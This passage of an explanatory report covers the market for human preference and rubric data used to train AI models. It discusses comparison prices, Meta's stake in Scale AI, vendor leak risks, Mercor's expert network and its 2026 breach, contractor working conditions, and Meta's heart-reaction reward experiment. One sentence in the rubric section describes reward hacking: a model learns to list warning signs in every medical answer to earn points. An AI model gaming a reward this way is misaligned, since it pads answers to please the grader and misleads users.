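Hugging Face's team also commissioned No Robots, a dataset of example answers written by people. Timing matters much less for this kind of data because a well-written answer doesn't depend on which model the buyer is training. The buyer can learn how to use it months after the contract has ended.

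Lambert took part in the purchase and gives no test scores, so his account can't show how common such failures are. But he thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never contributes to a final model, and he regards this as a normal cost of the business.

### The price of a usable comparison

Published prices for a single comparison run from well under a dollar to $20. The lowest come from academic work. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports spending $720 on 2,000 comparisons through Mechanical Turk, or 36 cents each. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 67 cents for a comparison of two summaries, based on Google Cloud's list price of about 11 cents per 50 words and excluding the cost of training raters and hiring experts. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of 6.3 yuan, about 90 cents at the time, for having three people judge a pair.

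Lambert's figures are much higher. At the start of 2025 he put a human preference at roughly $5 to $20. The 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook says about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. (AI feedback, by his estimate, costs less than a cent.)

The length of the texts explains part of the gap. At Google's list price, a comparison of Llama 2's average length would cost about $1.70. The type of rater probably explains more. If a comparison takes five minutes, a vendor charging 67 cents takes in $8 per hour of rating, which must cover the rater's pay and the vendor's own costs. A vendor charging $10 takes in $120 per hour, enough to hire people with professional skills, but not the most expensive ones. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), so five minutes of a lawyer's time costs $33.

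Suppose, then, that a buyer has $500,000 and pays $10 per comparison. It gets 50,000 comparisons, which would keep about 17 people busy full time for six weeks. If it discards 40% of them, 30,000 remain, and each usable comparison has cost $16.67. In general:

cost per usable comparison = price / (1 − share discarded)

The 40% is only an illustration, since Lambert doesn't give an overall figure. The share of data lost depends largely on the size of the early batches. If the vendor delivers six equal batches and the buyer discards the first two, the buyer loses a third of the data and pays $15 per usable comparison. If the batches instead contain 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 12,000 and 12,000 comparisons, discarding the first two loses only 12% of the data, and each usable comparison costs $11.36. A gradual start therefore saves money and gives the vendor time to recruit.

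Having several raters judge each pair costs more than two weeks of poor work at the start. If three people judge each pair at $10 a judgement, the same $500,000 covers about 16,700 pairs. Discarding 40% of those leaves about 10,000, at $50 each. These figures exclude the cost of the buyer's own engineers and of the computers that generate answers for raters to judge.

虎嗅 (Huxiu), in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), reports that Chinese developers now calculate the return on data purchases. They test how much a supplier's data contributes to a model and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. The article also quotes prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a single record of how someone used an application. Such a record can contain far more than one comparison, so these prices aren't directly comparable with prices per comparison. They still tempted the founder of a profitable application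 company, whose contact at the Chinese developer DeepSeek advised him to give up on products and sell data.

### What laboratories spend in total

Lambert gave two estimates of the cost of Llama 2's preference data in his July 2023 post, *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM*. He put it at about $25 million in the summary and more than $8 million in the main text, where he had lowered it from $20 million after noticing that he had priced the data by prompt instead of by comparison. For 1.4 million comparisons, $8 million is about $5.60 each and $25 million is about $17.60.

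The lower estimate fits better with his later ones. In *The state of post-training in 2025*, he estimates that Llama 2's post-training cost $10–20 million in total, including staff and computing. For Llama 3.1, he guesses more than $50 million, partly because about 200 people worked on its post-training. Meta hasn't confirmed any of these numbers.

Zhu and Kang tried to estimate spending across the industry. They calculated that the combined 2024 revenue of large data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

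The comparison is uneven, though, because vendors' revenues come from all their customers and every kind of data they sell, while the computing costs cover only the final training runs of six models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they leave out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. Vendor revenue also excludes raters whom developers employ directly, which understates spending on human data. The ratio is therefore poor evidence that a typical laboratory spends more on people than on computing, but it suggests that human data had become a major expense.

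Vendors have grown a great deal since. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it (roughly $560 million) from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from The Information, which had seen a financial document. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch figures from August 2026, reports annualised gross revenue of $2 billion for Mercor, more than $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. Gross revenue includes what vendors pay their workers, which at Mercor is about two-thirds of the total.

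Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Preference comparisons account for an unknown share of these sums. Vendors also sell example answers, test questions, rubrics (written lists of criteria for scoring an answer) and simulated software in which models practise tasks. Lambert writes that, apart from comparisons, developers now use people mainly to write prompts and work on problems at the limit of what models can do. Vendors' revenue could therefore keep rising even if developers bought fewer comparisons than Meta did in 2023.

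## Meta's stake in Scale AI and the risk of a shared vendor

A developer that buys preference comparisons reveals a lot about its unreleased models to the vendor. Large vendors work for several competing developers at once, so each developer has to trust the vendor to keep its secrets from the others. In early 2025 the best-known of these vendors was Scale AI, whose customers included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta, and in June of that year Meta bought almost half of the company.

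### What Meta bought

The first reports of the price of Meta's stake in Scale AI relied on unnamed sources. RTÉ's *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion dollar stake* gave $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, while Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) gave around $15 billion and noted that the shares have no voting rights. Later coverage uses $14.3 billion, which values Scale at about $29 billion, roughly double its earlier valuation.

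Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory but stayed on Scale's board. He took roughly ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Meta confirmed his move and said the two companies would work together more closely on training data. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

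### Which customers left, and why

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million there in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Five people told Reuters that Google planned to cut ties because of Meta's deal with Scale. Google declined to comment. The evidence on other customers is thinner. Reuters reported that Microsoft was also backing away, and one source said xAI wanted to leave.

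OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving Scale but gave a different reason. Just after the deal, its chief financial officer had said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI was phasing Scale out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, that the phase-out had begun before the deal, and that OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could offer.

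The case that Meta's stake drove customers away therefore depends mostly on Google and on anonymous sources, but it is still fairly strong. Although Google had been spreading its work across more vendors for over a year, it reportedly began moving all its key contracts elsewhere and talking to Scale's rivals within a week of the news. OpenAI's explanation is also plausible, since Forbes had reported that it had been winding down its work with Scale for months, though a company has little to gain from saying publicly that it fears a supplier will leak.

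Scale's competitors soon reported a rush of new customers. Handshake's chief executive said demand had "tripled overnight", and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. Both companies were trying to win over Scale's customers, so their claims may be exaggerated.

In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and ended the contracts of 500 other workers. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Scale also cut the number of teams in its generative AI division from 16 to five. Droege told staff that the division had grown too quickly and that demand had shifted. His explanation is consistent with the loss of Google as a customer, but also with ordinary overexpansion.

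### What a vendor learns from a preference project

Suppose a developer finds that a new model it is preparing gives poor answers about company accounts. The developer orders 20,000 comparisons from a vendor, to be made by accountants and delivered over two months.

The raters need answers to compare, so people outside the developer now read the output of an unreleased model every day. They can see what it does well and roughly how it compares with models already on sale. The instructions show them what the developer considers a good answer, for example whether the model should refuse to estimate a missing figure or give a range. The order shows where the model is weak, because developers tend to buy judgements in the areas where it most needs improvement. Since vendors book raters weeks ahead, the delivery dates suggest when the developer plans to finish training.

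In June 2025, Business Insider was able to open instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential and given to Scale. The manuals described what Google thought was wrong with Bard, its chatbot at the time, including its trouble with complex questions.

A developer's written instructions may be worth more to a rival than its comparisons. The comparisons are between answers from the developer's model, so they are off-policy data for the rival and a poor guide to its own model's mistakes. The rival could still reuse the prompts or train its model to imitate the preferred answers. But instructions on how to handle a hard kind of question apply to any model, and getting them right takes a developer months of trial and error.

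A vendor can learn only a limited amount, because it doesn't need the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the training code, and it may never hear whether its data helped.

Concealing the customer's name offers only modest protection. According to a report in The Information, quoted by Interconnects, Scale flew contractors to Austin, Texas, for several days of rating and writing. About 50 of them worked on a project they learned was for Bard.

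### Scale's promises and what they leave open

Scale responded to its customers within a week. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), the company promised that Meta would have no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. It said that it stores each customer's data separately and that outside firms test its security. It also said that Wang would take no part in daily management and that the board's rules provide for directors to step aside when a conflict of interest arises. Droege said in an interview that Meta, a customer since 2019, would get no preferential access, according to the South China Morning Post's *Scale AI CEO stresses start-up’s independence after Meta deal* (2025).

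Suppose Scale kept all these promises. Its customers would still have had reasons to worry.

Wang and his colleagues can keep every document confidential and still remember, after leaving Scale AI, which kinds of data Google was buying in large quantities and which projects it had dropped. Nobody can show whether such a memory influenced a decision at Meta, perhaps not even the person who made it.

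Another risk is that the vendor could favour its part-owner when assigning good raters. When two customers want the same 50 physicists in the same month, the vendor decides who gets them. A customer that receives weaker raters can see that its data is worse, but it can't tell whether the cause was favouritism or an ordinary drop in the vendor's quality that month.

A developer also doesn't need to think a leak likely in order to leave. If p is the probability of a serious leak, L the damage it would do and S the cost of changing vendors, leaving pays when

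p × L > S

If, hypothetically, the damage would be $500 million and switching vendors would cost $5 million, leaving is worth the cost once the probability of that damage, p, exceeds 1%. According to Reuters' sources, the usual structure of data-labelling contracts would let Google move its work quickly, which keeps the switching cost, S, low. Scale could hardly have convinced its customers that p was below such a threshold, because they could not observe whether it was keeping its word.

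The strongest argument in Scale's defence is that its business depended on a few large customers, so one proven leak to Meta could have ended most of it. A leak would also have damaged Meta's own $14.3 billion investment, and Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. These are good reasons to doubt that Meta would have asked for other customers' files. They are less reassuring about the risk that Scale would favour Meta when assigning raters, or that people would pass on what they remembered of other customers' plans, because either would be almost impossible to prove.

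Wang's role at Scale has also grown, at least on paper. In June 2025 the company compared him to any outside director. By July 2026 he was chairman of the board, according to Scale's press release announcing a new chief executive (Scale AI, 2026), and he was still Meta's chief AI officer. The promise that directors will step aside from conflicts therefore has to cover the chairman.

### Spam and public documents

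Two press investigations in June 2025 gave customers reasons to doubt Scale that had nothing to do with Meta.

Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale programme meant to supply Google with specialists, and Landymore summarises its findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot. Former workers said that many spammers were still paid and that some whom Scale had removed disguised their location to return. A former manager of the review queue said nobody verified that contractors had the degrees clients had asked for, and recalled receiving 800 spammers at once.

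Scale called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be largely true, since the documents are good evidence that spam came in but don't establish how much of it reached Google. Some of the countermeasures were crude. Supervisors shut out contractors from whole countries, such as Kenya and Pakistan, and used a tool called ZeroGPT to spot chatbot text. Such detectors are often wrong, and they can't catch a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on it.

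In the other investigation, Business Insider's reporters could read thousands of pages of project material in 85 Google Docs because Scale had let anyone with the link open them. Jackson notes that the files included private emails and confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI, and that outsiders could edit some of them. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had switched off public sharing on the systems it manages.

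This report is more damaging to Scale's promise to keep customers' data apart, because anyone, including Meta, could open the files. Scale probably used public links because they are the quickest way to get instructions to thousands of contractors who come and go, whereas setting up an account with the right permissions for each contractor takes work. Scale would have the same reason to use public links under a different owner, and independent vendors have also had security failures, such as the breach at Mercor.

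### Several vendors at once

A developer can divide its work among several vendors so that none of them sees all of it. This also makes it easier to leave any one vendor, which is probably why Google could plan such a quick exit from Scale. It may also keep prices down.

The main drawback of using several vendors is less consistent ratings. The raters from NVIDIA's two HelpSteer3 vendors, for example, used the same scale differently. If a developer mixes such data without correcting for the difference, its reward model may learn each workforce's rating habits. The developer can measure the difference by sending some comparisons to both vendors. For an order of 50,000 comparisons at $10 each, duplicating 5% adds $25,000. The developer must also negotiate each contract, answer each vendor's questions about the instructions, and discard some early work from each.

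Dividing the work among vendors makes a leak less harmful but more likely. If each of three vendors has a 2% chance of a leak, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. The vendors may also share workers. Lambert points out that vendors can't stop their contractors from working elsewhere, so the same person may rate one developer's answers through Scale and a competitor's through another vendor on the same day.

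### Raters on the payroll

A developer can instead hire its own raters. It then controls who sees its models, and raters can ask the researchers questions directly. Lambert expects growing pressure to do this, to save money and gain control. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Reuters that many laboratories wanted in-house raters after the Meta deal, though Mercor has a commercial interest in this because it sells the recruiting technology they would need.

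A developer that employs its own labelers loses flexibility. xAI had built up a team of about 1,500 people to label data and train its chatbot Grok. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 of them, mostly generalists, while planning to hire many more specialists. A vendor's customer would have changed its next order, but xAI had to dismiss a third of the team, and those people left with the same kind of knowledge that a vendor's staff would have had. The team had not made vendors unnecessary either, since xAI was also a customer of Scale.

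Meta has tried using its own staff to label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes engineers whom the company drafted for this work in a new unit of 6,500 people. Some called it "the gulag", and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Engineers understand what the data is for and can judge code well, but their time is expensive and this wasn't the job they had applied for. Meta resorted to this a year after buying half of a labelling company, which suggests that owning a vendor doesn't guarantee a supply of the right people.

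In-house teams also struggle to cover rare subjects. A developer might need a tax lawyer for 20 hours and a marine biologist for 10, which is too little work to justify putting either on the payroll. Lambert thinks demand for such niche data will keep developers buying from vendors.

### Stricter contracts

Contracts can forbid a vendor to reuse data, require it to keep the customer's files separate, and give the customer the right to inspect. According to Lambert, vendors already say they don't reuse data across contracts. But customers have difficulty finding out when a vendor breaks the rules. Journalists, rather than an audit by Google or xAI, brought Scale's open documents to public attention.

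A contract can also let the customer leave if the vendor changes hands. Such clauses typically apply when an investor acquires a majority of the votes, but Meta took a minority stake with no voting rights. A useful clause would have to apply whenever a competitor makes a large investment in the vendor or senior staff leave to join a competitor. Negotiating this takes time, and a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get it.

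The developer could also tell the vendor less, by leaving out the reasons for an instruction or splitting a project so that no group of raters sees the whole. But raters do better work when they have detailed instructions, examples of typical failures and someone to ask. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors all three, and a developer that withholds them to protect its plans will probably get worse judgements.

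### Scale and Surge after the deal

Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up from $870 million. In a review of the year, Scale AI (2026) wrote that its data business had done best in the second half of 2025, after the deal, and had become profitable. The company didn't say how much of its revenue came from Meta, which had agreed to extend its business with Scale as part of the deal, so the total could have grown even if most of Meta's rivals had left.

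Scale plans to shift away from labelling. It builds AI applications for companies and governments, and in July 2026 it expected this business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that it has also cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves leading AI developers. Scale still claims to supply many of the major laboratories, but it didn't name them in its July announcement. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) listed some of Scale's customers in December 2026, and Meta was the only developer of leading models among them.

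Surge AI was well placed to take the work that Scale lost. It recruits raters through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation, and its customers have included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, which would make it larger than Scale by revenue even before the Meta deal. Surge had grown without outside investors and was seeking its first, at a valuation above $15 billion. It publishes no accounts, so its progress since then is harder to follow than Scale's. No model developer owned a share of Surge in the summer of 2025, which was a real advantage. But a customer that moved there from Scale still shared a vendor with its competitors and still relied on that vendor's assurance that it kept their projects separate.

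## Mercor and the market for expert judgement

Mercor, another of Scale's competitors, also gained from the Meta deal. It began in 2023 as a recruitment service that used AI to interview engineers. AI developers kept asking it for people who could produce training data, and supplying them became its main business. In June 2025 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the turbulence at Scale had brought Mercor a surge of inquiries. TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025) also reports his view that demand was shifting from academics to working professionals such as doctors, lawyers and bankers.

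### Why developers pay for experts

A general rater can spot an answer that misses the question or contradicts itself, but strong models rarely make such obvious mistakes. Suppose two answers explain how to take a new skin medicine. Both are fluent and well organised, but one recommends an unsafe dose. A rater without medical training has little besides style and length to judge them by.

Hiring more general raters is an expensive way round this. If each of them picks the safe answer 55% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote needs about 160 of them to be right 90% of the time. At $1 per comparison, that costs about $160. Mercor has offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. At that rate, five minutes costs about $21 in pay. The real gap is probably wider, because general raters often share biases.

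Foody also argues that models now master almost any test soon after someone writes it, so developers are short of new tests in new fields. That would explain the preference for practitioners. A law professor can check whether a memo states the law correctly, but a lawyer who writes such memos for clients also knows what they need to contain. Mercor is paid to supply practitioners, so Foody has a financial interest in this argument, though it seems basically right.

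### From a question about ibuprofen to a score

Developers often ask experts to write a rubric for one task. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this to designing the bar exam for lawyers.

Suppose a doctor working through a vendor writes this prompt: "I'm 68 and take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knee?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely. On many projects the doctor must first check that the prompt is a "stumper", contractors' term for a question the current model gets wrong, because the developer learns little from questions its model already handles. The doctor then writes criteria for grading answers and decides how many points each is worth. Another worker reviews the criteria, and the doctor may also write an ideal answer.

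The developer's model now produces two answers. Answer A is short and advises against ibuprofen. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but it ends by saying a few days of ibuprofen is fine if the patient takes it with food.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor approves it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
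| Suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Warns that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 25 | | 19 (76%) | 15 (60%) |

The rubric gives A its own score and shows where A lost points, whereas a preference comparison would have shown only that A beats B.

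The score depends heavily on the weights, though. If the doctor had given the first criterion 5 points instead of 10, A would have scored 14 out of 20 (70%) and B 15 out of 20 (75%), and training would have favoured the answer that recommends ibuprofen. A doctor who would choose A without hesitation could easily write weights that favour B, whereas a preference comparison doesn't require anyone to assign weights.

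The main advantage of a rubric over a comparison is that it can score new answers to the same question. If the doctor spends three hours on the prompt and the rubric at $150 an hour, the total is $450, which would otherwise buy 36 five-minute comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the model may answer the question hundreds of times, and the rubric can score every answer.

At that volume, another model usually judges whether each answer meets each criterion, and it can make mistakes. Rubrics can also lead to reward hacking. For example, a model that earns 3 points for listing warning signs may learn to list them in every medical answer, even one about a sore throat.

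Rubrics work well for tasks whose requirements an expert can write down. They work less well for the goldfish poems, although Mercor has also recruited poets, at up to $150 an hour, to improve models' understanding of structure and emotional expression.

### What Mercor earns and what it pays

Mercor is a private company, so the best figures on its business, including the $614 million for the first half of 2026, come from financial documents that reporters have seen. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, that was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year.

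Contractors receive about two-thirds of this revenue, so Mercor's margins are modest. 茄子 puts its gross margin (what remains after direct costs) at 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At 33%, a customer pays roughly $150 for an hour of work that earns the expert $100.

The larger revenue figures in the press are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Mercor's annualised $2 billion for June 2026 corresponds to about $167 million in that month. Large projects in this business can stop without notice, so one good month may be a poor guide to the next. The research firm Sacra estimates that the annualised figure had reached $3 billion by the end of October, above the $2.8 billion Mercor had told investors to expect by the end of the year.

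Mercor says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts their number at 30,000. The daily figure is consistent with the leaked accounts, since $4 million a day is about $1.46 billion a year, or two-thirds of $2.2 billion.

It also works out at only $133 per contractor per day, which is 80 minutes of work at $100 an hour. Whatever the top rates, the work must be part-time, low-paid or both for most contractors. Pay varies widely. A video editor in Houston applied for a job paying up to $45 an hour and ended up writing captions for clips, while thousands of contractors on one project for Meta tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour.

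In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) claims that Mercor has a network of more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If 30,000 people work for Mercor at a time, that is 0.6% of the network, so most of the five million are probably people who have registered or applied. Mercor has said it accepts only 1–2% of applicants.

### Are experts really scarce?

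Foody also writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Mercor's growth and the rates it offers dermatologists support this. The United States alone has more than 800 occupations, so Mercor has many fields left to cover.

But many contractors spend more time looking for work than doing it. One with a graduate degree applied for dozens of Mercor projects and got three. Late in 2025, Mercor ended the Instagram project and invited its contractors to do what they described as the same job for $16 an hour, 24% less. Thousands accepted. The pay cut suggests that Mercor was not short of workers.

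A vendor can have too few experts in one field and too many in another, because experts can't stand in for one another. It might find only 50 of the 200 paediatric cardiologists a customer wants while thousands of screenwriters wait for any task. So if a vendor's chief executive says that demand is three or four times supply, the ratio means little without the profession and the rate of pay. Pay matters because more cardiologists would make time for the work at $1,000 an hour.

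The supply of experts also depends on conditions outside the AI industry. Many of Mercor's contractors joined after losing a job or failing to find one, and Mint links the large number of applicants to a weak market for office work. Developers may find experts harder to hire if that market recovers.

Demand within a single field can also fade as models improve. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics wrote three or four rubrics a week for most of a year, until he could barely find one question a week that the model got wrong. The project then ended, and five months later he still had no new project. Total demand may keep growing, as Foody says, but it grows by moving from one profession to the next, and demand for an individual expert's knowledge can end quickly.

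### Many vendors, few customers

Developers can spread their purchases much more easily than vendors can spread their sales. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 suppliers of human data work. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. SOMO relied on public information, so these are probably undercounts. SOMO also found that a few large clients often dominate a vendor's business, as Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* reports.

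Mercor's largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the first half of 2026, customers other than foundation-model developers brought in only about $55 million in total. This reliance on foundation-model developers gives them the power to demand lower prices, change their instructions halfway through a project or leave.

Mercor plans to sell more to AI start-ups and large corporations, and has named Citi as a customer. It forecasts that foundation-model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. This is ambitious, because even if those developers' spending stayed at its June 2026 level of about $1.8 billion a year, Mercor's other customers would have to spend more than $3.6 billion a year, about 20 times what they were spending then.

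The company also forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. If customers still paid $150 an hour, a margin of 56% would leave $66 for the expert. Mercor could avoid cutting pay by selling products that it makes once and sells repeatedly, such as ready-made datasets or simulated software. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds such simulations. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, points out a possible conflict of interest, because Foody had personally invested in Deeptune.

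### The breach of March 2026

Mercor depended on a few customers, so a security failure was especially dangerous. In March 2026 attackers reached the company through LiteLLM, a free tool that developers use to connect their software to AI models. In a supply-chain attack like this one, attackers tamper with a component that many companies build into their systems, and any company that installs the altered version runs the attackers' code.

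Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* links the attack on LiteLLM to the hacking group TeamPCP. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed responsibility for the Mercor breach and published samples of what it said was stolen data. The samples included material referring to the company's Slack messages, records from its ticketing system, and two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

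Mercor confirmed the breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. It also said it had acted promptly to contain the problem and had hired outside investigators. Its spokesperson didn't comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data.

The Slack material may worry model developers most, because vendors use Slack to pass on customers' instructions and answer raters' questions. Nobody has shown publicly that a rival obtained such information this way.

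Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, unnamed people told WIRED, and other large developers began to reconsider theirs. Spreading work across several vendors gives limited protection against this kind of attack, because they may all use the same free tool.

Contractors filed several class actions in US federal courts in April, and Bianet reports that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor requires contractors to install software that monitors their work, partly to stop them using chatbots. Screenshots from such software can show unreleased answers, confidential instructions and private messages, so this check on data quality may have made the breach more harmful.

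Meta hadn't resumed work by July, but the breach did little visible damage to Mercor's growth. Its annualised revenue rose from $760 million in early 2026 to $2 billion in June, although the value of the lost Meta contracts is unknown. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier. The investors included NVIDIA, which trains its own models. Foody didn't mention the breach in the announcement or say whether Meta had come back.

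### Why the work stops and starts

Much of the instability of expert work comes from the way developers buy data. Suppose a developer finds its model weak in chemistry. It orders a batch of tasks, then pauses the project while it tests whether the batch helped. It may then issue new instructions that make each task take longer. The vendor's quoted price is now too low, so the vendor allows less time per task or cuts the experts' pay. If the model has improved enough, the project ends.

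Ordering in batches lets the developer avoid paying for data that doesn't help, but contractors bear most of the burden. A screenwriter whose essay appears in askhoma's *I Work in Hollywood* signed up for 20 hours a week over two months. She got 10 hours a week for two weeks, with constant interruptions, before the project ended one morning without notice. The communications expert whom Bianet interviewed went from 20 paid hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, and spent unpaid hours refreshing the page, hoping for a task.

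Mercor replies that contractors choose when and how much to work. A spokesperson said the work is project-based, so it can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

### Do bad conditions produce bad data?

The most direct evidence on time limits comes from a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write something they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The customer therefore received a chatbot's guess about where models go wrong instead of the specialist knowledge it was paying for.

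Mercor acknowledges that it has caught some contractors using AI and says its monitoring software helps to prevent this. But the software can record less time than contractors actually work. Some switch it off while they read instructions, or finish slow tasks unpaid, because they fear losing their place if they exceed the time target. The recorded times then make the target look realistic to the vendor, and whoever sets the next one may make it shorter.

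Cancelling a project wastes what its raters have learned. If a new rater's first ten hours produce mostly unusable work, a project that lasts 20 hours per person loses half of what it pays for, while one that lasts 170 hours loses about 6%. Bringing in hundreds of new people halfway through has a similar effect, especially if they can't get questions answered. Bianet's interviewee said that team leaders on her project rarely answered requests for clarification, even as the rubrics kept changing.

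A link between working conditions and data quality is therefore plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Bianet also describes research led by Utrecht University, which found that unpredictable work causes anxiety and burnout. That research mainly covered simple, low-paid tasks, and it concerned workers' health rather than the accuracy of their judgements. A vendor could test the link fairly cheaply by giving a random half of its raters more time and comparing how often reviewers correct each group's work, but it would have little reason to publish the result either way.

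The strongest reason to doubt that Mercor's data is poor is that customers keep buying it. Developers can measure whether a batch improves their models, and Mercor's revenue probably wouldn't have grown so fast if most of its data were useless. But the data may well be worth its price and still be worse than it would be if the raters had more time.

### Contractors or employees

Vendors in the United States generally treat raters as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. In several class actions against Mercor, the plaintiffs argue that it controls the work so closely that the raters are employees. Surge faces similar claims. In April 2026 Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million, a little over 1% of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims that included misclassification, unpaid waiting time and screen monitoring.

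Losing such a case would cost a vendor far more than that settlement. Mercor's raters receive two-thirds of its revenue, so if making them employees raised their cost by 20%, its gross margin would drop from 33% to about 20% unless it raised its prices. Vendors also face a trade-off, because their quality controls, such as monitoring screens, setting target times and requiring training, are also evidence that they control their workers.

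Legal trouble can put a vendor out of business. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama, a labelling company that had worked for both Meta and OpenAI, told its creditors in November 2026 that it was winding down.

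## Hearts in Meta AI and thumbs in ChatGPT as training signals

A developer with a popular chatbot can also train on its users' reactions if it has permission to use their chats. Meta has described a controlled experiment in which it rewarded a model for earning heart emojis from users. OpenAI has described a ChatGPT update that it trained partly by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward, and that it withdrew within days.

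### Why Meta chose the heart

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained the chatbot to earn more of these hearts. They argue that paid raters follow the researchers' rules, so the raters' choices may not match what users care about.

To choose a reaction, the researchers looked at which ones were associated with new users staying. They compared the share of each user's first-day messages that got a given reaction with whether the user was still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how many prompts the user had sent and how often they had generated images. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

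These are weak relationships. For someone who sends ten prompts on the first day, 10 points is one extra heart. If 30% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds raise that to about 32%. The heart may not reflect a better answer either, since people who enjoy chatbots probably give more hearts and come back more. Han and colleagues also chose hearts because they are clearly positive and Meta AI gets a lot of them in total.

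### 100 million messages for 100,000 hearts

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to estimate how likely an answer is to get a heart. They used 1 million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Hearts made up 10% of the examples, compared with only about 0.1% of messages in the product. A model trained on examples with the product's rate could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart.

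At that rate, finding 100,000 different hearts takes about 100 million messages:

100,000 / 0.001 = 100,000,000

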